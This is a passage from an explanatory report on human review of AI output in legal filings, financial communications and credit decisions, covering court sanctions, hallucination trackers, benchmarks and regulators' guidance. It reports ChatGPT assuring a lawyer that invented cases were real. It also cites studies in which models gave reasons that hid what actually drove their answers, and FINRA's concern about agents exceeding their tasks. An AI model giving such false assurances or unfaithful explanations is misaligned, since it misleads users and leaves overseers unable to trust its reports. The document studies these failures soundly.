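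The fake *Varghese* opinion begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then turns into a dispute about Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to let board. Its citation leads to an unrelated case, so anyone who looked it up would have seen the problem in minutes.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases. In May he gave the court screenshots of this exchange to show that ChatGPT had assured him the cases were reliable. In June he said instead that he had already suspected *Varghese* was fake, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion about the chatbot. Castel treated the change in his account as evidence of bad faith.

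The question was not a check on either account, because no information came from outside the model, as with the two-answer method in the abstention experiment. Schwartz already had better evidence, because he had searched for the case and failed to find it.

The lawyers made their first admission on May 25. In June Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reports that he also ordered them to notify their client and every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's brief. Much of the penalty was therefore for what they did once others had found the error. The ruling also matters for ordinary practice, because it found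 that LoDuca's trust in a colleague he had known for decades didn't count as an inquiry.

### Who owes the check

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a subtler error in *Farris*. The trial court had appointed Steven Howe to represent John Farris, who was appealing part of his sentence for drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to create a first draft of the brief, and Howe then worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations in the brief that don't appear in the cited sources.

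All the sources were real, but the brief cited one decision as having reversed a longer sentence when it had upheld one. Looking up the citations in a database would not have revealed such errors. Six hours of editing didn't reveal them either, because Howe evidently worked mainly on the draft and spent too little time on the sources.

The judges held that Howe, as attorney of record, couldn't leave the supervision of AI-generated work to "staff" and that the supervisor should have been "himself or another attorney". He lost his fee for the appeal and faces possible discipline, and the court replaced him, which delayed his client's case. The phrase "another attorney" leaves some room to delegate the reading, but *Mata* shows that delegating gives little protection to a signer who asks the other attorney no questions.

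Stephen Aarons, a lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction to the New Mexico Supreme Court, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained false police testimony and witnesses who didn't exist, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In September 2026 the justices fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and announced that they would refer him for discipline. Aarons said that it was an honest mistake and that he hadn't understood how far AI could hallucinate.

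A citation checker would not have helped Aarons, because the invented statements were about the trial and could be checked only against the transcript. A lawyer who takes over a case for the appeal, as he did, also can't rely on memory of what the witnesses said. The person who signs therefore has to check the record as well as the law, and a certificate limited to legal authorities would not cover the record.

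Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over false authorities in one brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who files in the local court for a team based elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. He still had a duty to check the brief, but its late arrival and his frankness seem to have spared him the fine.

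Other courts weigh conduct in the same way. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026). Vaquill quotes the court as saying it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) and made them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. *Sixth Circuit sanctions attorneys for fake citations*, from the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, lists the aggravating factors, including the lawyers' defiance of the court's order to explain themselves.

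English courts reached similar conclusions in *Ayinde*, a claim against the London Borough of Haringey. The claimant's papers cited five fictitious cases, which the solicitors described as "minor citation errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that Mr Justice Ritchie referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, which fall on the lawyers themselves. The judge couldn't establish that AI had produced the cases, but he didn't need to, because citing a fake case is improper regardless of how it was produced.

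In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court then considered the matter alongside a claim against Qatar National Bank, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client. The court decided against contempt proceedings in both cases, but said that heads of chambers (the offices that barristers share) and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands their duties when using AI. New Law Journal reports that the profession can expect judges in later cases to ask whether heads and partners took these measures. The furniture company's lawyer and his firm could therefore both have to explain themselves.

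Some documents need to be checked by someone other than a lawyer. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A lawyer can compare such a statement with the interviews, but only the witness can confirm that it reflects what she means.

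### What the case count can and can't show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. It had 1,522 cases in late May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 on October 10, of which 1,492 were American. Robert (2026) reports in the ABA magazine article *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had reached 2,334 by November 23.

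Each entry is a decision in which a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing. As a rule, the court must have found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin also includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged. Many of the 2,334 cases ended in a warning or an order to explain rather than a punishment. Vaquill found professional sanctions in only 116 of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer.

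People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries on Vaquill's count, or 59%, against 39% for lawyers. In the British barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of the 100 entries are classed as self-represented, 18% as lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed cases. Employment Tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where people often appear without a lawyer, supply 45% of it, so the two countries' percentages may differ because of the courts each list covers.

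A self-represented person makes the same promise under Rule 11 but has no law licence to lose. In entries from May 2026, a federal judge fined one litigant $1,000, an Ohio court fined another $100, and a Florida court barred a third from filing anything further without a lawyer. Most of the other self-represented litigants received a warning or an admonishment.

These numbers can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI. If American lawyers had filed 100,000 papers with AI help, 587 bad ones would be about 0.6% of the total, compared with about 0.006% if they had filed ten million. The number of bad filings is also uncertain, because the database omits errors that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Charlotin doesn't "think there are that many cases, all things considered".

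The same gap affects conclusions about who makes the errors. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices responsible, half were solo practitioners and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less, perhaps because they have fewer assistants and cheaper research subscriptions, but the sample can't separate that explanation from two others: small firms are very common, and large firms may be better at catching errors before a judge writes about them.

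Trends in the case counts need the same care. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. These figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarters refer to decision dates, more than 200 older decisions must have entered the database late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. The decline may be real, but it is likely to be smaller than the current counts suggest.

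Sobel, Liu and Park examined citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 for *A Typology of Typos*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They detected no spike in invalid citations after chatbots arrived, and roughly 6% of citations were defective in every year.

The study doesn't rule out that AI adds errors. Even several thousand fake cases would be hard to see among the defective citations in millions of filings, and the researchers stress that telling a hallucination from a human slip at that scale is very difficult. An invented case like *Varghese* is also worse than many defective citations, because a reader can still find a real case when its citation has a wrong digit. For law firms, the study is useful as a baseline. Before anyone used AI, a brief with 50 citations would have had about three defective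 ones on average, so a firm that checks only its AI-assisted drafts will miss many errors.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

Controlled tests can measure an error rate because the researchers choose the questions and check every answer. The best-known test of commercial products is *Hallucination-Free?*, by Varun Magesh and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025. They fixed their method and more than 200 legal questions in advance, then put the questions to three products that use retrieval (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and to GPT-4 for comparison. Some questions rested on a false premise, such as the one about the imaginary Judge Wilgarten.

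The researchers found that the commercial tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, counting misgrounded citations as well as false statements. A single error was enough for the whole answer to count as a hallucination. If errors were independent, a lawyer who asked the best tool ten questions as hard as those in the test would have about an 84% chance of receiving at least one hallucination, though many everyday questions are easier.

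Those rates are for 2024 products, which the suppliers have since changed. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. Newer tests measure different things, so their results can't simply replace the old range.

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, tested how well models write whole briefs in American cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports Harvey's finding that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Some relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Much of this would count as accurate under the 2024 definition. A needless concession, for example, contains no false statement, and only a lawyer who knows the client's case would notice it.

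Two academic benchmarks from autumn 2026 divide errors more finely. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) has 19 subcategories just for errors of legal substance. One is citing Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles, which a simple lookup would catch. Another is citing the right statute and article but the wrong paragraph, which a lookup would miss. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) examines individual claims, with attention to cases where a model has the correct document but still distorts it, as when the memo on bonuses leaves out the exception for guaranteed ones.

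*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the problem in filings now often involves false quotations or statements of law. This fits Charlotin's view that better tools have reduced the number of invented cases. That number could therefore fall while the remaining errors are harder to find, as the three quotations in *Farris* were.

Wholly invented cases have probably become rarer in the output of good legal tools, since software can check whether a case exists. It remains unclear how often today's commercial products misstate real cases. The old range of 17% to 33% is a poor guide, since the current rate could be higher or lower.

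### Special certificates or existing duties

Some judges want each filing to include a certificate in which the lawyer discloses the use of AI or confirms having checked its output. Others think Rule 11 and the professional rules already cover the problem.

Pfefferkorn argues that every court should require every lawyer to declare that they understand how fallible AI tools are and have taught their staff the same, and that every state bar should require training. Pfefferkorn's reason is that warnings in the press and from the ABA reach only those who read them. Howe told the Sixth Circuit that he wasn't familiar with CoCounsel, and Aarons said he hadn't grasped the risk. If either had signed such a declaration beforehand, he might have reconsidered, and he certainly couldn't have used that excuse.

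Courts also have a practical reason to want the check done before filing, because otherwise they and the other side have to do it. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* quotes one court calling the burden an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

Opponents can point to *Mata*, where LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that his paper's contents were true, though he had not opened any of the cases it cited. A second declaration probably would not have stopped him. Pfefferkorn concedes that some lawyers would certify that AI tools are unreliable and still file a brief containing AI errors.

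A certificate about AI use also has to define AI, which is getting harder. The tools in Pfefferkorn's sample include Grammarly, which many people use to correct their spelling. Some lawyers may not realise that they have used AI. A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court in 2026. The case is understood to have come from an AI response during an internet search, according to a Guardian passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A lawyer in that position could honestly answer no if asked whether AI had helped with the document.

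Sobel, Liu and Park argue on principle that courts shouldn't treat citation errors differently according to their origin, because they see no difference in form between a hallucination and any other citation error. A false quotation in a brief does the judge the same harm whether a model or a tired associate wrote it. But there is still one reason to treat AI differently. A model can invent a dozen detailed cases, along with their text, whereas a person who misremembers a page number usually has a real case in mind.

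Courts have taken different approaches to requiring certification. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule but declined to adopt one. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, imposed certification only on a firm it had already found at fault, for two years. It also fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before the court for six months. A federal judge in Missouri required a self-represented litigant to attach a certification to every future filing. The Florida rule covers the authorities in a filing and doesn't mention software, which avoids the problem of defining AI and also catches human errors.

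Evidence is weak both for and against the claim that penalties deter lawyers. Penalties have grown since April 2025, when a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. By the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government, an Oregon court had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois firm and one of its partners owed their opponents $59,500. The number of cases rose over the same period. Vaquill counts 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

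The rise in cases despite fines doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because far more lawyers now use AI and judges have learned to look for its errors. Hicks cites a survey in which the share of law firms' summer trainees who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. Without the fines, the number of cases might have risen faster. Individual stories show only that some people are hard to deter. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised the court not to cite nonexistent cases again, then cited more in the next sentence.

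The decline during 2026 is no easier to interpret, because larger fines, new court rules and better software all came at the same time. To isolate the effect of certificates, researchers would have to compare courts that require them with similar courts that don't, before and after the requirement began. They would also need a random sample of filings, since a court that requires certificates may look harder for violations and so appear to have more of them.

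## Checking duties and risk warnings in financial work

A lawyer who signs a brief usually has to check it. Financial rules more often require someone else, such as a supervisor or an outside auditor, to do the checking, but only for certain outputs. Suppose the furniture company's owner receives three documents written by a language model: a brokerage firm's newsletter, a personal investment recommendation and a draft tax return. American rules require a supervisor at the brokerage firm to approve the newsletter before it goes out, but they don't generally require a second person to read the recommendation or the tax return before the owner gets them.

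| Output | Who checks it, and when | Main American source |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter or advert to more than 25 ordinary investors | A registered principal, before use | FINRA Rule 2210 |
| Letter to 25 or fewer | Whoever the firm's own procedures name | FINRA Rule 2210 |
| Personal investment advice | The broker or adviser, before giving it | Regulation Best Interest for brokers; fiduciary duty for advisers |
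| Tax return | The paid preparer, before signing | Treasury Circular 230 for licensed practitioners; penalties in the tax code |
| A listed company's audited accounts | An outside auditor, with a second partner's approval before release | PCAOB standards |
| A bank's statistical model | Experts independent of its developers, usually before first use and again later | Guidance from the banking regulators, which is not enforceable |

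### Approving communications to investors

A registered principal is a supervisor who has qualified for the role under the rules of FINRA, the brokerage regulator. Whether a principal must approve a text in advance depends partly on how many people receive it, and language models make this test harder to apply. A firm that once sent the same newsletter to 1,000 customers can now send 1,000 different versions, each about that customer's holdings. It isn't obvious whether that counts as one communication to 1,000 people or as 1,000 private letters.

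FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) acknowledges that firms find the approval requirement hard to apply to AI-generated text, and that the speed and volume of such text make it harder. A principal who spent three minutes on each of 5,000 messages a week would need 250 hours, which is full-time work for about six people.

FINRA therefore proposed to drop the blanket requirement. Each firm would decide in writing which kinds of communication need a principal's approval first, based on factors such as the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, and whether the text recommends an investment. A firm could still choose to approve everything. One that sent some communications without prior approval would have to train its staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence of both. Comments closed on September 11, and FINRA would still need approval from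 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, to change the rule.

For AI-generated text, the proposal would allow a firm to shift much of its human effort from checking documents to checking the tool. FINRA suggests that a firm could consider the experience of the people who validate or supervise the software, and it accepts AI as part of a firm's review system if the firm has vetted and tested it and keeps monitoring it. The principal might then read 100 of the 5,000 messages. If 50 of the 5,000 (1%) were misleading, the sample would contain one of them on average, and the other 49 would reach customers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the messages are about, since an invented rate of return does much more harm than a wrong branch opening time.

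FINRA expects no material loss of protection, because the ban on false or misleading statements would stay and firms would remain responsible for everything they send, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But penalizing a firm later doesn't help an investor who has already bought the product.

The notice also contains some of the best available figures on how well approval works. Firms must file certain communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one first. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms had filed after first use and found that 10%, or about 17,000, broke the rules despite this approval. Among 1,295 filings from firms in their first year, 69% broke the rules.

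These numbers show that a principal's signature often fails to stop a bad communication, which weakens the case for requiring one every time. But they could also mean that first drafts are poor and that firms need more review. To tell which, FINRA would need to know how many bad drafts principals rejected, and it never received those drafts. The filings also aren't a random sample of what firms send, and the notice doesn't separate human-written from AI-generated text.

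### Advice, tax returns and audits

Rules on personal advice concern whether a product suits the customer, so a recommendation can break them even if every sentence in it is true. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty that covers the whole relationship. British advisers have to assess suitability, including the client's objectives and ability to bear losses.

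Suppose a model recommends that the furniture company's owner put $200,000 into a private credit fund, which lends to businesses outside the banking system. The model describes the fund's holdings and fees correctly, but the owner needs the money for payroll in six months, and these funds limit withdrawals. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that investors in one large fund asked to redeem about 10% of its shares in the second quarter of 2026, roughly twice what such funds typically allow. A fund that held to that limit would pay out about half of each request. An adviser who had asked what the money was for would reject the recommendation, even though it would pass a fact-check.

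FINRA's latest oversight report, the subject of Almazora's article, lists having a principal approve every customer's purchase as one way firms can reduce the risks of private credit. The regulator is proposing less advance approval for communications in general, while listing more as an option for a product that customers can't easily get out of.

A tax return relies on the preparer's signature instead of a second reader. Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for lawyers, accountants and other licensed practitioners who deal with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), requires due diligence in preparing returns. A practitioner may generally rely in good faith on what the client provides, without verifying it, but has to ask questions if the information looks wrong, inconsistent or incomplete. If the furniture company's sales ledger covers only eleven months, the accountant has to ask about the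 twelfth. The accountant can't rely on a deduction suggested by the software as client information, because the client didn't provide it.

Under Circular 230, a practitioner who relies on another person's work is also presumed to have been diligent if they took reasonable care in choosing, training and supervising that person. The presumption refers to a person, so an accountant would be unwise to assume it extends to a language model.

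Many paid tax preparers fall outside these rules. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the IRS couldn't use its authority over practitioners to regulate people who only prepare returns. They must still sign the returns, and the tax code penalises any paid preparer who understates a client's tax by taking an unreasonable position. The penalty is $1,000 or half the fee for the return, whichever is greater. The client also signs the return, under penalty of perjury, and still owes the tax.

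Audits have the most elaborate checks. The auditor collects evidence from outside the accounts, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance, and a partner who didn't work on the audit must approve the report before the firm issues it. The auditor still offers only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one big enough to matter to investors. A model's $2,000 error in notice pay could therefore remain in a large company's audited accounts without anyone having failed in their duty.

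### Bank models

Banks were checking statistical models long before they used chatbots. From 2011, the main American guidance was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for predicting which borrowers will default.

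Bankers use the term "validation" for checking such a model. Reviewers examine its assumptions and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. If a model predicts that 4% of 2,000 loans will default, the bank expects about 80 defaults. If 130 borrowers default, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank has to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

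The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to get it fixed. Ofqual's advisory group lacked that standing when an algorithm lowered students' grades in 2020.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a model that predicts defaults but not a language model that summarises the borrower's file for the loan officer. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to work out suitable controls for the excluded tools from their existing risk management. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

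The exclusion makes some technical sense, because a bank can compare a predicted default with what the loan actually did, but a summary has no such outcome. A bank can still test a summarising tool on files its staff know well, but somebody has to decide what a good summary must include, and the tool may summarise the same file differently the next time.

In November one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled the gap by giving its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. The OCC, which supervises national banks, calls these systems "Super Intelligence", the term a recent executive order prescribes for AI in general. According to the OCC (2026), the strength of a bank's controls could depend more on the possible consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier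 than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human involvement, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If an AI agent sends refunds to customers, an employee in the loop approves each one, while an employee on the loop monitors the refunds and can halt them. The second arrangement is much cheaper, but the employee may notice a wrong refund only after the money has left, so it suits actions that the bank can reverse.

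Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks. It shows them what examiners may ask about. The OCC used AI to help prepare it and says a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content.

### What regulators have said about generative AI

FINRA has given the most detailed advice of the securities regulators. Its 2026 oversight report came out in December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, the number of AI uses FINRA had observed grew from three to fifteen in a year, and summarising documents was still the most common. FINRA encouraged firms to keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias.

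Those logs are useful when somebody finds an error months later. If a firm learns that one version of a model confused gross and net returns, it can use the log to find every letter that version produced. Without a log, it would have to reread all its letters or wait for complaints.

A year later, in its report for 2027, FINRA said that a quarter of its member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share of the year before. Almazora describes FINRA's concern that agents may go beyond their intended task and compound hallucinated errors. For example, an agent that invents a customer's age may then choose a product to suit that age and fill in the order. FINRA suggests safeguards such as keeping agents out of trading and payment systems altogether, which limits the damage even when nobody spots the invented age.

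The SEC has no special rule on generative AI. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when firms use predictive technology with investors, so it relies on general duties of care and honesty. It has also fined firms for exaggerating their use of AI. Its 2027 examination priorities include "super intelligence threats", according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*.

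Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) similarly said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. It points firms to the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, and to rules that make named senior managers answerable for parts of the business. It also set up a scheme in which firms test AI systems with its support. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' approach as "wait and see" and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. General duties don't go out of date with each new model, but a firm may not know how much checking is enough until the regulator objects.

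American investment advisers must give clients a brochure describing their business, and some now mention AI in it. *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit using AI* (Green, 2026) reports on a study of 388 brochures, of which 23.7% disclosed that the firm used AI and 27.6% warned about AI risks. At least 15 firms therefore warned about AI without saying they used it. Some may have meant other companies' AI, but a client who reads such a warning can't tell whether it applies to the advice they receive.

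### Reasons for refusing credit

An American lender that refuses someone credit has to explain why. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and failing to reach the lender's minimum score isn't specific enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notice helps people correct mistakes in their records and improve their chances next time, and makes discrimination harder to hide.

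A language model can write a clear and sympathetic refusal letter that gives the wrong reason. Suppose the dismissed sales manager applies for a car loan. The lender's scoring model requires 600 points, and he gets 570. Compared with applicants who only just passed, he lost 60 points because his credit card balances were close to their limits and gained 30 for a long record of paying on time. The scoring model doesn't use employment. The lender has a language model write the letter from the application file, which mentions the dismissal, and the letter says the loan was refused because of "unstable employment".

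The explanation is false because employment had no effect on the score, but it is plausible, and a reviewer who compared it with the file would find the dismissal there. The manager might spend months finding a steady job, reapply and fail again, when paying down his credit cards would have got him the loan.

The lender can find the real reason by changing one fact at a time and running the scoring model again. The applicant still scores 570 with a new job, but he scores 630 and passes with ordinary card balances. The commentary allows more than one way to identify the main reasons, including the comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the minimum. Whichever method the lender chooses, the reasons have to come from the scoring model, and the language model should only put them into words.

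This is harder if the language model also makes the decision, because it has no list of points to consult. If asked for its reasons, it may give an explanation that doesn't describe what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning before answering, used a planted hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may report their reasons more accurately, but a lender would need more than a persuasive letter to show that the stated reasons were the real ones.

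### What the standard warnings were for

Investment adverts carried warnings long before AI products did. The best known is that past performance is not a reliable guide to future results. British and EU rules require a version of this warning when a firm advertises past returns, and American fund adverts need similar wording. The warning is meant to stop readers from assuming that a good record will continue. If 1,000 funds each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 would do so five years running by luck alone. An accurate advert for one of those 31 could still lead readers to expect a sixth good year.

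"Capital at risk" corrects a different assumption, that an investment is like a bank deposit and the customer will at least get the original sum back. The phrase is abstract and omits how much is at risk and how likely the loss is. For high-risk investments, the FCA now prescribes blunter wording, which begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest".

Risk warnings are most informative when they include a number. A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on a price, usually with borrowed exposure, so a customer who deposits $500 for a $10,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price falls 5%. In 2018 the EU's securities regulator required CFD providers to state what percentage of their retail customers' accounts lose money. National regulators had found that between 74% and 89% did. The FCA later made the requirement permanent in Britain. Providers recalculate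 the percentage every three months, using customer accounts from the previous year. Customers can use it to compare providers, and those who feel sure of winning can see that most customers lost money.

"AI can make mistakes" resembles "capital at risk" more than the CFD warning, because it names a danger without giving its size and stays the same when the product improves or gets worse. A tax software company could do better by having accountants check a random sample of its tool's answers every quarter and printing the share that contained an error. This figure would be an average, so it wouldn't identify which answers were wrong. The company would also have to define what counts as an error, as the dispute over "hallucination-free" legal tools showed. Experiments would be needed to find out whether customers would act on the figure.

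None of these warnings excuses a false statement. A brokerage firm that invents a 12% return breaks FINRA's rule against misleading communications even if the correct warning appears underneath.

### How financial answers go wrong

Financial errors can survive a check of the sources because the faulty step often lies between two correct numbers. Suppose the furniture company wants to borrow, and the bank requires interest cover of at least 4, meaning that a year's operating profit must be at least four times a year's interest. The company's accounts contain these figures:

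| | Full year | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $480,000 | $130,000 |
| Interest | $160,000 | $40,000 |

The AI tool cites the right page but wrongly reports that "the company's operating profit covered its interest 12 times". It divided the full year's profit of $480,000 by the fourth quarter's interest of $40,000. Dividing by the full year's interest of $160,000 gives the correct ratio of 3, so the company fails the bank's test.

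A reviewer can find both $480,000 and $40,000 in the accounts, divide them, and get 12 without noticing the error. To notice it, the reviewer has to read the column headings or already know roughly what ratio to expect. Someone who remembered that last year's ratio was about 3 would wonder why it had quadrupled.

Mistakes with units can be easier to notice. Accounts often state figures in thousands, and a model that misses this for one of the two numbers used to calculate interest cover will be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Few bankers would believe a result of 3,000. A reviewer can easily catch an invented figure by looking for it in the source, but one who only checks whether it sounds reasonable will probably let it through.

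Researchers have measured such errors with tests that have known answers. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) contains 537 questions that experts wrote about companies' official filings. Models could search the web and the SEC's database, and the best, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information they needed for simplified American tax returns, and counted a return as correct only if every line it evaluated was right. The leading models of mid-2025 completed fewer than a third of the returns correctly. They misjudged who qualified for tax breaks and made arithmetic mistakes.

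The models also misused the official tax tables. For most incomes below $100,000, the table charges everybody within a $50 band the same tax, so a model that applies the percentage rates directly can be a few dollars out. Strict scoring marks that return wrong, just as it would a return that missed a $2,000 credit. A client would care much more about the credit, so the share of returns marked wrong overstates how often a model makes a costly mistake.

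Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these scores shouldn't be read as the error rates of current products. The types of error are more useful to a reviewer, who can check the period, the unit and the eligibility rules whichever model did the work. If the model only extracts figures and ordinary, tested software calculates the tax, the reviewer can concentrate on whether the model extracted the right ones.

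There is less evidence about how many errors reach clients. More than six in ten financial professionals believe that an AI-generated error has made it into work for a client, according to a survey that Randall (2026) describes in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*. The survey doesn't establish the headline's claim about most firms, because it recorded what individuals believed, and several of them may work for the same firm or have the same incident in mind. It also couldn't count errors that nobody noticed. It doesn't show what share of documents contain errors, but it does suggest that firms' checks regularly fail.

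### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 such an error became public in Australia. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and software it used to penalise jobseekers who missed their obligations. The department published the report in July.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a work he had never heard of. The work didn't exist. Rudge found about 20 errors in all, including other nonexistent academic sources and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, with the judge's name misspelled.

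The department published a corrected version in October. It removed the false quotation and references, and disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model for part of the work. Deloitte didn't say publicly that AI had caused the errors. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, so the government still paid for most of the report. The department maintained that the substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

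Rudge was less easily satisfied, because in several places the new version replaced one false reference with five or more real ones. This suggested to him that the original claims had never been based on any particular source. Correcting a reference restores the link between a claim and its evidence if the writer read the study and only mistyped its title. But if a model wrote the claim first and then made up a reference, finding real studies afterwards shows only that somebody has published something similar. The reviewer then has to ask whether the report's writers would have included the claim if they had started from those studies.

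Deloitte's reviewers and the department's staff could have found the false references by looking them up, as Avianca's lawyers did with the cases in *Mata*. Rudge spotted the first one without looking it up because he knew his colleague's work. A government department can't count on having such a reader for every report, and this one had hired Deloitte partly so that it wouldn't need one.

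## Human review in hiring, appraisal, pay and dismissal

Anyone could have found Deloitte's false references by checking a library catalogue. A claim that an employee communicates badly is harder to check, because much of the evidence may exist only in colleagues' memories. Employers use language models and older scoring software to produce many such claims, and the people they describe often never see them.

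A recruiter can check a CV summary against the CV, but this takes up time the summary was meant to save. For a background check, a reviewer can go back to each record from courts, universities and former employers to make sure that it isn't about somebody else with the same name. To check an interview score, the reviewer needs the recording and the scoring criteria. If a model drafts a reference, only the referee can say whether it is true. Disciplinary reports and appraisals describe events that witnesses may remember differently. Rankings are the hardest to check, because no record will show that the applicant in 14th place should have been sixth.

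### An appraisal from three short notes

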